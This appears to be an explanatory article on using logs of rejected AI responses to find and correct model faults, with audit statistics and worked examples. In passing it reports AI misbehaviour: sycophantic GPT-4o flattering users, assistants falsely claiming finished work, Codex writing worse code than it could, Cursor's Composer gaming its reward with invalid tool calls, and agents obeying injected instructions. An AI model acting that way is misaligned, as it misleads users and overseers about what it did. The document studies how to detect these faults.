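# Learning from rejected AI responses: finding a language model's faults and correcting them by training

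## What a rejected response is, and how it can be used to correct a model

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on language models. A person or another program usually checks what the model produces. For example, a user clicks a thumbs-down button, a programmer ignores a suggested line of code, an automatic test fails, or a safety program blocks an answer. A filter is any person or program that decides whether a response is acceptable. A rejected response is one the filter turns down, and a passed response is one it accepts.

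Developers often store rejected responses in a rejection log, together with the prompts (the inputs) that led to them. Ordinary use of the model produces this log, so developers need little extra work to collect evidence of what the model does badly, and they can turn that evidence into training material. But the log records the filter's decisions, which are often wrong.

### How a model writes, and how training changes it

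A language model writes in small pieces, or tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The program picks one, adds it and repeats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

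The pick usually involves some chance, so one prompt can lead to a good response today and a bad one tomorrow.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. Training changes these weights. A model first learns to predict the next token from an enormous amount of text. Correction from rejected responses comes later and uses two methods.

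In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. A rejected response is not directly useful for SFT until someone writes a better one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes updating ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on ideal responses, then applying RL with scores from several sources. For mathematics or code, the score can come from an automatic test. Where no test exists, developers often use a reward model, a model trained to score responses in place of a person. They usually train it on preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt,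 one marked as better and one as worse. Lambert calls the worse one the "rejected completion", which can mislead because one response in every pair is marked as worse even when both are good.

### Where rejections come from

A thumbs-down is the plainest way for a user to reject a response. OpenAI says it usually means that something went wrong, but also that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The click also gives no reason for the rejection. A request to regenerate an answer is weaker evidence, because the user may only be curious what else the model would write. An edit is much more informative, because it shows both that the user was dissatisfied and what they wanted instead, though another user may want something different. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies deployment logs that pair each response with the user's edited version.

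In conversation, people mostly reject a response by replying to it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort negative replies into four kinds in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake without correcting it, points out a mistake and corrects it, or asks for something missing ("Could you label y-axis in this plot?"). They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative.

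Many of these complaints apply only to the person who made them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, though nothing was wrong with the first recipe. The researchers used a model to select the complaints with lessons useful for everyone who might ask the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and judged 86.1% of them correct.

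Declined code suggestions are the most common rejections and perhaps the hardest to interpret. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of the Copilot suggestions they saw. One reason is that sometimes nothing on the screen determines what the programmer will do next, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), from the company behind the Cursor code editor. A declined suggestion can therefore be correct code that the programmer didn't want.

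Human reviewers, whether paid annotators or in-house experts, can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Before OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify what was wrong. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

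A test or checker runs the code or compares an answer with a key. The result is repeatable and shows that the response failed that particular condition, but not why it failed or whether the condition was the right one. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pioneer Agent* that a failure caused by a badly formatted prompt can be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

Safety classifiers are programs that recognise categories of harmful content. Developers add them around a model to block dangerous inputs or outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A block is evidence that the text resembles a forbidden category, but the text may still be harmless. For example, a classifier might block a correct, useful and harmless answer to a pharmacist who asks what dose of a drug is fatal.

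A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and developers reject a response when its score falls below a threshold or below that of a competing response. The score comes without a reason and only approximates human judgement.

A language model acting as judge can supply a reason for rejecting a response. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had judge models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, and work out what the assistant had done to cause it. In one conversation, the assistant promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it could not do the work. The assistant was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, in conversations where the user's mood worsened. The judge's reason is still a model's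 output and needs checking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately damaged good responses and had a model revise them with and without a user's complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint repaired the damage, a strong judge preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases if a small model had written it, and in 54.6% if a larger model had.

### The verdict and the truth

Two questions apply to every response: did the filter reject it, and was it faulty? The answers are independent enough to need a table.

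| | Faulty response | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter rejects it** | deserved rejection | false rejection |
| **Filter passes it** | miss | sound response, passed |

The vegan pasta complaint is a false rejection, at least if the aim is a model that serves everyone. Misses are harder to picture because the log doesn't show them. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small models as customer-service agents for simulated customers. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell whether the agent had done the job. A separate model read their reactions and accepted the attempts that seemed to have satisfied them. It read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

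In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant for office work gives 1,000,000 responses in a month. Its filter rejects a response if a safety classifier or a judge model flags it, or if a user presses the thumbs-down button. The filter rejects 20,000 responses, or 2%, and passes the other 980,000.

These figures give only the totals of the table's two rows. The 20,000 rejected responses may be nearly all faulty or largely sound. Among the passed responses, each percentage point that is faulty means 9,800 misses, almost half the number of responses in the log. The 2% is therefore the rejection rate, and the developer does not yet know the fault rate. A fall in the rejection rate could come from a better model or from a laxer filter.

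### Errors and misalignment

Faulty responses have different causes. Some are errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or skill. For example, a model may mistranslate a sentence from a language that rarely appeared in its training data. To correct this, the model needs to learn more of that language.

Misalignment is a fault in which the model pursues or favours something its developers did not intend, though it could have done otherwise. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives an early test for it that is still useful. A model is misaligned with the user's intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations that call for A from those that call for B. Codex, for example, tended to write worse code than it could when a prompt contained subtle bugs. The gap widened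 in larger models, which makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation.

*No More, No Less* (2026) gives more recent evidence that the two are separate. It tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line, and placed instructions the user had never given in the material they worked with. The agents' skill at the task was only weakly related to their restraint from doing anything else. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent tested but scored comparatively low for keeping to the user's task. In one run, three agents met an unrequested instruction to save a system version number to a file, and only Claude Opus 4.7 did not follow it.

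Writers use "misalignment" in different senses. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, contrasts "misaligned goals" with "execution errors", and includes misunderstandings under misaligned goals, as when a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes every file. Under the Codex definition, that is misalignment only if the model was able to tell what the user meant. Sheahan uses the word even more broadly, to include confident answers about an earthquake that relied on out-of-date sources.

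The text of a bad response rarely shows whether the model could have responded well, so someone has to find out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how a measurement can confuse misalignment with a lack of ability. Some tests score a response as misaligned when it departs from a reference answer, so a model that has only forgotten the fact scores as more misaligned than before. The paper therefore measures ability separately and raises a warning when a retrained model's ability score falls more than 5 percentage points below the original model's.

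### Withholding, discarding and adjusting

A withheld response is one the user never sees. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports on a filter for GitHub Copilot that withheld 25% of completions, 95% of which users would have rejected. Withholding protects the user immediately, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will write the same thing again. In the invented example, only the classifier and the judge can withhold a response, because a thumbs-down arrives after the user has read it.

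Discarding happens later, when developers choose training data and leave the rejected response out. GitHub uses model graders to remove ambiguous samples from the data for Copilot's edit suggestions. Kongsilp's agents trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Discarding changes the model through the examples that remain, but the training doesn't mark the rejected response as something to avoid.

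Adjusting means that the rejection itself acts on the weights, for instance as a low score in RL. Jain gives a simple version of the arithmetic behind Cursor's code suggestions. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Training on such a score pushes the model to stay silent when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's actual score was more complicated, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and use stayed constant, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain came from unwanted suggestions that no longer appeared, which is what the score asked for and is different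 from writing better code.

Discarding a bad response, rather than using it to adjust the model, can itself create a fault. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples in which its coding agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Failed attempts received a low score but invalid calls brought no penalty, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

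### From the log to a corrected model

Training a model directly on the log can make it worse. Atreja and colleagues, at the company Fastino Labs, tested this on artificial logs with increasing amounts of noise. Naive retraining lowered performance by up to 43 points, while their automated system, which diagnosed the failures before training and checked for damage afterwards, improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios. The company built both the system and the test, and the models were small, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. Diagnosing first and checking afterwards is still sensible, and with an audit added at the start, the steps are as follows.

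1. Record. The developer stores each of the 20,000 rejected responses with its prompt, the verdict, the part of the filter that gave it, and the versions of model and filter. A sample of the 980,000 passed responses belongs in the record too, because the misses are there.

2. Audit. Reviewers re-examine a sample of the rejections and estimate how many were deserved. False rejections call for a repair of the filter, and training on them would teach the model to avoid sound responses.

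3. Sort. The developer groups the real faults into kinds of fault, each with a pattern that someone can describe, such as "reports progress on work that never took place".

4. Trace. For each kind, the developer looks for the cause. The model may lack knowledge, the training examples may contain the fault, or an earlier scoring rule may have encouraged it. Sometimes the cause lies outside the weights, as with a search tool that returns old pages. This is also the point at which to ask whether the fault is an error or misalignment.

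5. Update. The developer writes corrected examples, builds preference pairs or changes the score, and trains the model again. The training mix includes replay data, examples of what the model already does well, so that it does not lose them.

6. Check. The new model faces a held-out set, meaning prompts that played no part in the diagnosis or the training. The developer also looks for regressions, things the old model did correctly and the new one does wrongly; Atreja and colleagues' system tolerates at most two in its test set. Since a model can learn to satisfy its filter and keep the fault, the developer adds an independent check, whose mistakes should not coincide with the filter's. If the update survives, the new model goes into use and a new log begins.

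## What to record, and how to count what the filter misses

A developer can learn very little from a thumbs-down stored without its conversation. Each entry in the rejection log must contain enough information for someone unfamiliar with the case to understand what happened, run the prompt again and decide whether the filter was right. Here is one entry from the hypothetical office assistant.

| Field | Entry |
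|---|---|
| Identifier and date | 0088314, 14 May |
| User | pseudonym u-5c19; allows use of conversations for training |
| Prompt and context | The user attached a budget spreadsheet and asked the assistant to correct the totals and send them to the finance team. Tools available: read file, edit file |
| Full response | "I've corrected the totals and emailed the finance team." Tool calls: one file edit |
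| Model version | assistant 4.2 |
| Filter version | judge model 7, instructions 3 |
| Score and threshold | 0.81; the judge rejects at 0.75 or above |
| Stated reason | The record of tool calls contains no email |
| Other responses to the same prompt | Ten more: four claim to have sent the email, six offer a draft instead |
| Later correction | Reviewer, 20 May: real fault. Better response: "I've corrected the totals. I can't send email, but here is a draft." |
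| Chance of selection for audit | 500 in 20,000 |
| Part of the log | diagnosis |

The entry lists the assistant's tools and tool calls as well as the visible text, because the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. This response would have been good if the assistant had had an email tool and used it.

Recording versions and thresholds helps explain changes in the log that have nothing to do with the model. If the office assistant's developer lowers the judge's threshold from 0.75 to 0.6, for example, the log grows even though the model is the same. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker, such as a lender, who scores each case and learns the outcome only if the score meets a threshold, so the threshold determines which outcomes the decision-maker can learn. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted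 Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often its users view content that breaks its rules. For each daily run, Pinterest stores the versions of the labelling model, its prompt and the written policy.

The ten extra responses show how often the fault occurs on this prompt. Four repeat the false claim, so the first was not a one-off. The other six show that the model can respond properly, which is half of what the Codex definition of misalignment requires. Running a prompt again can also expose faults that did not appear the first time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives extra runs to prompts that have had only a few, to find such failures.

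The stated reason gives the reviewer somewhere to start, and the correction can later become a training example.

### Why rejections cannot show how common a fault is

Rejection counts can rank faults in the wrong order, because a filter catches some kinds more often than others. A judge model can easily compare a claim of finished work with the record of tool calls, but it may have no way to check a price that changed last week. Suppose the filter catches 75% of the assistant's false claims of finished work and 5% of its out-of-date facts. If 3,000 rejections concern the first fault and 600 concern the second, the assistant actually produced 4,000 false claims and 12,000 out-of-date facts.

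User votes have the same weakness. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) report in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* that people up-voted fluent but wrong Tamil during a four-day public preview of their Tamil chatbot.

This is what statisticians call the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a small-loan company that had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, but there was no repayment record for a loan that the system would have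 granted and an officer had refused.

Without the missing outcomes, one can only calculate limits. D'Amour explains that the analyst first assumes that all the refused applicants would have repaid, then that all would have defaulted, and the true figure lies between the two results. For the office assistant, these limits are nearly useless. If all 20,000 rejections were deserved, the filter could be catching anywhere from 2% of faults, if all 980,000 passed responses are faulty, to 100%, if none of them are.

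Statistical adjustment cannot be relied on to correct for the missing responses. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under assumptions, including overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A fixed threshold violates overlap because responses that score below it never enter the log.

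A reviewer can still read the responses that the filter passed, whereas a lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The developer can therefore find faults the filter missed by storing passed responses with the same fields as rejected ones and auditing a random sample of them.

### Estimating the misses from two samples

The developer draws 500 rejected and 2,000 passed responses at random and mixes them. Reviewers then judge each one without seeing whether the filter rejected it.

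| | Responses | Audited | Faulty in the audit | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20,000 | 500 | 300 (60%) | 12,000 |
| Passed | 980,000 | 2,000 | 37 (1.85%) | about 18,000 |

The assistant therefore produced about 30,000 faulty responses, a fault rate of 3%, and the filter caught about 40% of them (12,000 ÷ 30,000).

A different random sample would have given a somewhat different count. The usual 95% interval for the share of faulty passed responses is

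0.0185 ± 1.96 × √(0.0185 × 0.9815 ÷ 2,000)

or roughly 1.3% to 2.4%. That means between 12,000 and 24,000 misses, and a filter that catches between 33% and 49% of faults. Sampling error in the 12,000 deserved rejections moves these limits by only about a point. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) prefers another formula, the Wilson interval, because the usual one is unreliable when errors are few. Here it gives 1.3% to 2.5%, so the choice hardly matters.

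Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those they must hand over to the other side. ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes the "elusion test" in *There is no one size fits all sample size*. The test takes a random sample of the documents the search excluded, but ACEDS warns that this sample alone can make a search look more complete than it is. If the office assistant's developer relied on such a sample alone and counted all 20,000 rejections as real faults, they would put the catch rate at 52%, which is too high. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recommend a separate sample for each stage that labelled or excluded documents. For the assistant, that would mean separately sampling the rejections by the classifier, the judge and users.

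In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average, although 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. A developer who sees that most rejections are deserved could similarly overestimate how many of the faulty responses the filter catches.

The closest parallel is in medicine, where doctors mostly do a biopsy when a first test looks abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group gives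 about 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, so the scan catches 57%.

This correction is unreliable when the sample contains few misses. If only 2 of the 40 biopsies had found cancer, the estimate would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. In a published heart study with 32 misses, Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the estimate by only three points either way. The assistant's developer found 37 misses, which is probably enough for a useful estimate. An audit of 200 passed responses would have found about four, and one more or one fewer would have changed the catch rate by several points.

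Reviewers make mistakes too, and when faults are rare, false alarms do the most damage. Suppose reviewers recognise a share r of the faulty responses and wrongly mark a share f of the sound ones as faulty. If the true share of faults is θ, they will report q = rθ + f(1 − θ). Dobi and colleagues solve this for θ:

θ = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

With r = 90% and f = 1%, the office assistant's 1.85% becomes 0.96%, or about 9,400 misses. The same correction raises the deserved rejections to about 13,300, so the filter catches 59% of faults, well above the range calculated earlier. A quick precaution is to have a second expert reread the 37 apparent misses. Similarly, when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, specialists recheck the findings that most influence the estimate before anyone treats the rise as real.

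A judge model can extend the audit far beyond 2,000 responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few trusted human labels with many from a judge and corrects for the judge's mistakes. The filter's own judge is a poor choice because it has already passed these responses.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

In a purely random audit, reviewers spend most of their time on good responses, which here made up 1,963 of the 2,000. Many of the faulty responses the filter missed probably scored just below the threshold, so the developer can sample more heavily there, as long as the calculation afterwards corrects for the uneven sampling.

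Suppose 80,000 of the passed responses came close to rejection and the other 900,000 did not. The developer audits 1,000 from each group, and reviewers find 150 faults in the first and 7 in the second. Treating these as one random sample would give a fault rate of 7.9% and 77,000 misses, which is far too many. To undo the weighting, the developer divides each fault by its chance of selection. A response near the threshold had 1 chance in 80, so a fault there counts as 80, and a fault elsewhere counts as 900:

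150 × 80 + 7 × 900 = 18,300

This estimate agrees with the first audit, and the margin of error shrinks from about 5,800 misses to 5,000. Reviewers now have 157 real faults to study instead of 37. This is also why each log entry stores its chance of selection.

Dobi and colleagues do this without dividing items into groups. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Over a year of daily use, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as weighting by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but hardly biases it. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the interval became 63% wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3%.

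Favouring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, an exponent set how strongly the sampling favoured risky items. Raising it from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When the exponent is too high, a few items with tiny chances of selection count for so much that the result depends on whether they are in the sample.

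Every response also needs some chance of selection, which Pinterest guarantees by adding a small constant to each item's score. In the example, the seven faults far from the threshold represent about a third of all misses, and nothing in the filter's scores indicated them.

### Dividing the log before anyone reads it

The developer needs the log to diagnose faults, build training material and test the corrected model. If the same entry is used for both training and testing, the test is too easy. A model trained on the budget conversation will probably handle that conversation correctly but may still invent emails in others. So the developer assigns each entry to one of these uses before anyone reads it, for example 50% to diagnosis, 30% to training and 20% to final testing.

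Assigning single entries at random is not good enough. If user u-5c19 made the same request five times in one afternoon, there is about a two-in-three chance that some copies end up in the final test and others in the rest of the data. Assigning all of a user's entries together prevents this.

Dividing by topic is stricter. If all conversations about calendars go into the final test, the developer can see whether a repair made with email examples also works for calendars, but will miss calendar-only faults during diagnosis. Dividing by date, with the latest week kept for testing, comes closest to real use, because an updated model always handles requests made after those it was trained on.

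When Atreja and colleagues' system starts from only a task description, it builds its validation set before training. When it repairs a model already in use, it keeps one test for past failures and another for regressions. Responses that passed the filter and that reviewers judged to be sound are good material for the regression test.

A test set can also stop being independent without entering the training data. Kumaresan and colleagues classify their test sets by whether each one influenced the design of training data, the choice between models, or neither, and they count only the last kind as held out. They set aside 108 messages from 43 preview sessions but then consulted them in three decisions about whether to accept a model, so by their own rule those messages were no longer an independent test. For their main comparison, they wrote 100 new prompts and kept them from every model until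 they had fixed their final candidate.

The people who read the final part to label it should not diagnose the faults or write the training examples, because a scenario written from memory of a test failure gives the answer away even if no words match.

### Consent and privacy

People share salary details, contracts and complaints about colleagues with an AI office assistant, and strangers may read these during an audit. The developer therefore has to find out who has agreed to this before drawing any sample.

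Sheahan says that OpenAI searched for faults only in conversations that users' settings allowed it to use for improving models. The published examples leave out direct quotations. Kumaresan and colleagues stored 534 messages and replies from 220 sessions, all with visitors who had ticked a consent box. They told these visitors that their feedback would improve the model, and cited that promise as a reason to train again when a first attempt at repair failed its test. Pinterest gives its labelling model the content but not the users' identities, keeps the results in tables with restricted access and time limits, and takes no action against anyone based on these labels. These are the developers' own accounts.

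If 60% of the office assistant's users allow their conversations to be read, the audit covers only those users, and the rest may ask for different things. The developer can at least compare the two groups' rejection rates without reading any conversations.

Users can also withdraw permission later. The pseudonym in each entry lets the developer find and delete everything from one person, including the copies set aside for testing. Deleting entries does not undo earlier training, so the developer should check permission again just before each update.

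## Finding the rejected responses that were not faults

In the office assistant's audit, 40% of the sampled rejections were false, which means about 8,000 in the whole log. The developer has to find them before training on the log. A filter can produce a share this large without being very bad, because the log stores only the responses it rejected.

### How label mistakes concentrate in a log

Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes/no questions, and a program rejects each answer that differs from a stored label. The labels are wrong for 5% of the questions, and the model's answers are independently wrong for 10%.

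The program rejects an answer if the model is wrong and the label is right (0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 950 answers). It also rejects an answer if the model is right and the label is wrong (0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 450 answers). If both are wrong, they agree, and the program passes a faulty answer. The share of false rejections in the log is

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) = 0.045 ÷ 0.140 ≈ 32%

The labels are 95% correct, but the log leaves out the 8,550 questions on which the model and the label were both right. The label mistakes therefore make up a much larger part of what remains. The share also depends on how good the model is:

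| Model's error rate | Deserved rejections | False rejections | False share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 350 | 11% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 72% |

As a model improves, it produces fewer real faults, but the number of false rejections hardly changes, so the log becomes less trustworthy. Once the model's error rate falls below that of the labels, most rejections are false. This remains true if the model and the people who wrote the labels tend to get the same questions wrong, although the other percentages change.

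The same thing would happen to the office assistant. If a new version produced half as many faults and the filter stayed the same, deserved rejections would fall from 12,000 to 6,000, but false rejections would stay at about 8,100. The false share of rejections would rise from 40% to 57%, so the developer needs a new audit for each new version of the model.

### Coding tests that reject correct programs

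SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI selected these tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates. Three experts reviewed each candidate, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

Many unfair tests remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

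In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The last seven tasks had other problems, so the 59.4% may include a few tasks whose tests were not at fault.

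This percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 tasks are 16% of the 500 but a much larger share of the tasks o3 failed, as expected from the yes/no calculation.

A broken test can also stop producing rejections without anyone repairing it. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

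OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and they judged 249 to be broken. The other 445 tasks were not inspected as closely, so some of them may be broken too.

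Some of these broken tasks have tests that check too little, so they pass incomplete fixes rather than cause false rejections. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

### Checkers that reject correct mathematics

An automatic checker can reject a correct mathematical answer because the same number can be written in many ways. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a model answered a probability question with 0.028672, and the checker rejected it because the answer key had 448/15625, which is the same number. On 500 problems, this rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 81 correct answers and passed 168 wrong ones.

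Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A widely used rule-based checker marked about 226,000 of the correctly formatted answers wrong. Two language models from different developers then reviewed these rejected answers, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct.

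The researchers read 200 of these answers and disagreed with the two models about only one. This check supports the figure of 87,000 but doesn't measure how many correct answers the models missed, so the true share may be higher. Correct answers were most often rejected because of ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

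Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without human labels by rewriting 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection was therefore a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The percentages show what to repair, but they don't predict how often a checker will fail in use, because real models don't produce all these variants equally often.

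Xin also changed correct answers to wrong ones. One checker accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. When the correct number was smaller than 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. There are exceptions. For example, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak coding tasks were defective, and rejected even the reference solution.

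False rejections can also cluster on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without an answer key and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. A developer who trusted its log would conclude that the model was much worse at hard problems than it was.

### When people reject sound responses

Reviewers often disagree about whether a response is faulty. Suppose two of them independently read the office assistant's 500 sampled rejections. Both call 270 faulty and 150 sound, and they split evenly over the other 80, so they agree on 84%. But each of them called 62% of the responses faulty, and two people who did that at random would still agree 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

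κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. If two reviewers each found 37 faults among 2,000 passed responses but had only 20 in common, they would agree on 98.3% of the responses, but kappa would be only 0.53.

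Reviewers sometimes disagree because of carelessness and sometimes because a case has no clear answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a collection in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers ranged from unanimous on some pairs to an almost even three-way split on others. More reviewers would not make the evenly split cases any clearer.

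Users may reject a sound response because they want a different style, overlook something it already includes, or change their minds. One useful test is whether the assistant could have foreseen the complaint from the conversation so far. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, then rejects it because it isn't vegan. The recipe was faulty if the user had asked for a vegan one at the start, but not if they first mentioned it in the complaint.

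Finding the complaints introduces more mistakes. Liu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find feedback in conversations that people had already labelled. Only 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. The human labels were also imperfect. Agreement between two researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact kind.

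Liu and colleagues also found that training a model towards responses that users liked and away from those they disliked can make the model worse. One reason may be that users sometimes praised the model for complying with inappropriate requests. Training on responses rewritten to address the complaint helped on short questions written for a test, but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the complaints are more useful than these results suggest. When a large model revised responses from real conversations, it resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases if it could read the complaint and 70% if it couldn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But in cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. An audit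 that relies on such a judge could therefore discard real faults that users noticed.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these numbers make it look, because another judge model decided which revisions had fixed the problem. That judge agreed well with a human check on artificially damaged responses (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). It seems that a complaint can help a reviewer find a fault, but neither the complaint nor a judge model's opinion is enough to determine whether there was one.

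### Relabelling without sight of the verdict

Reviewers in the audit should judge responses without being influenced by the filter. They again read a mixture of rejected and passed responses without seeing the filter's verdict, and the developer also hides its score and stated reason. If a question has a definite answer, reviewers work it out before looking at the stored label.

After recording a first judgement, reviewers read the filter's reason or the user's complaint, and may change their minds. For example, the user may have known that a figure in the budget was out of date when the reviewer did not. Storing both judgements shows how often the reason helped and how often it may simply have swayed the reviewer. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro similarly formed their own view from the task, tests and reference solution before using the automatic analysis.

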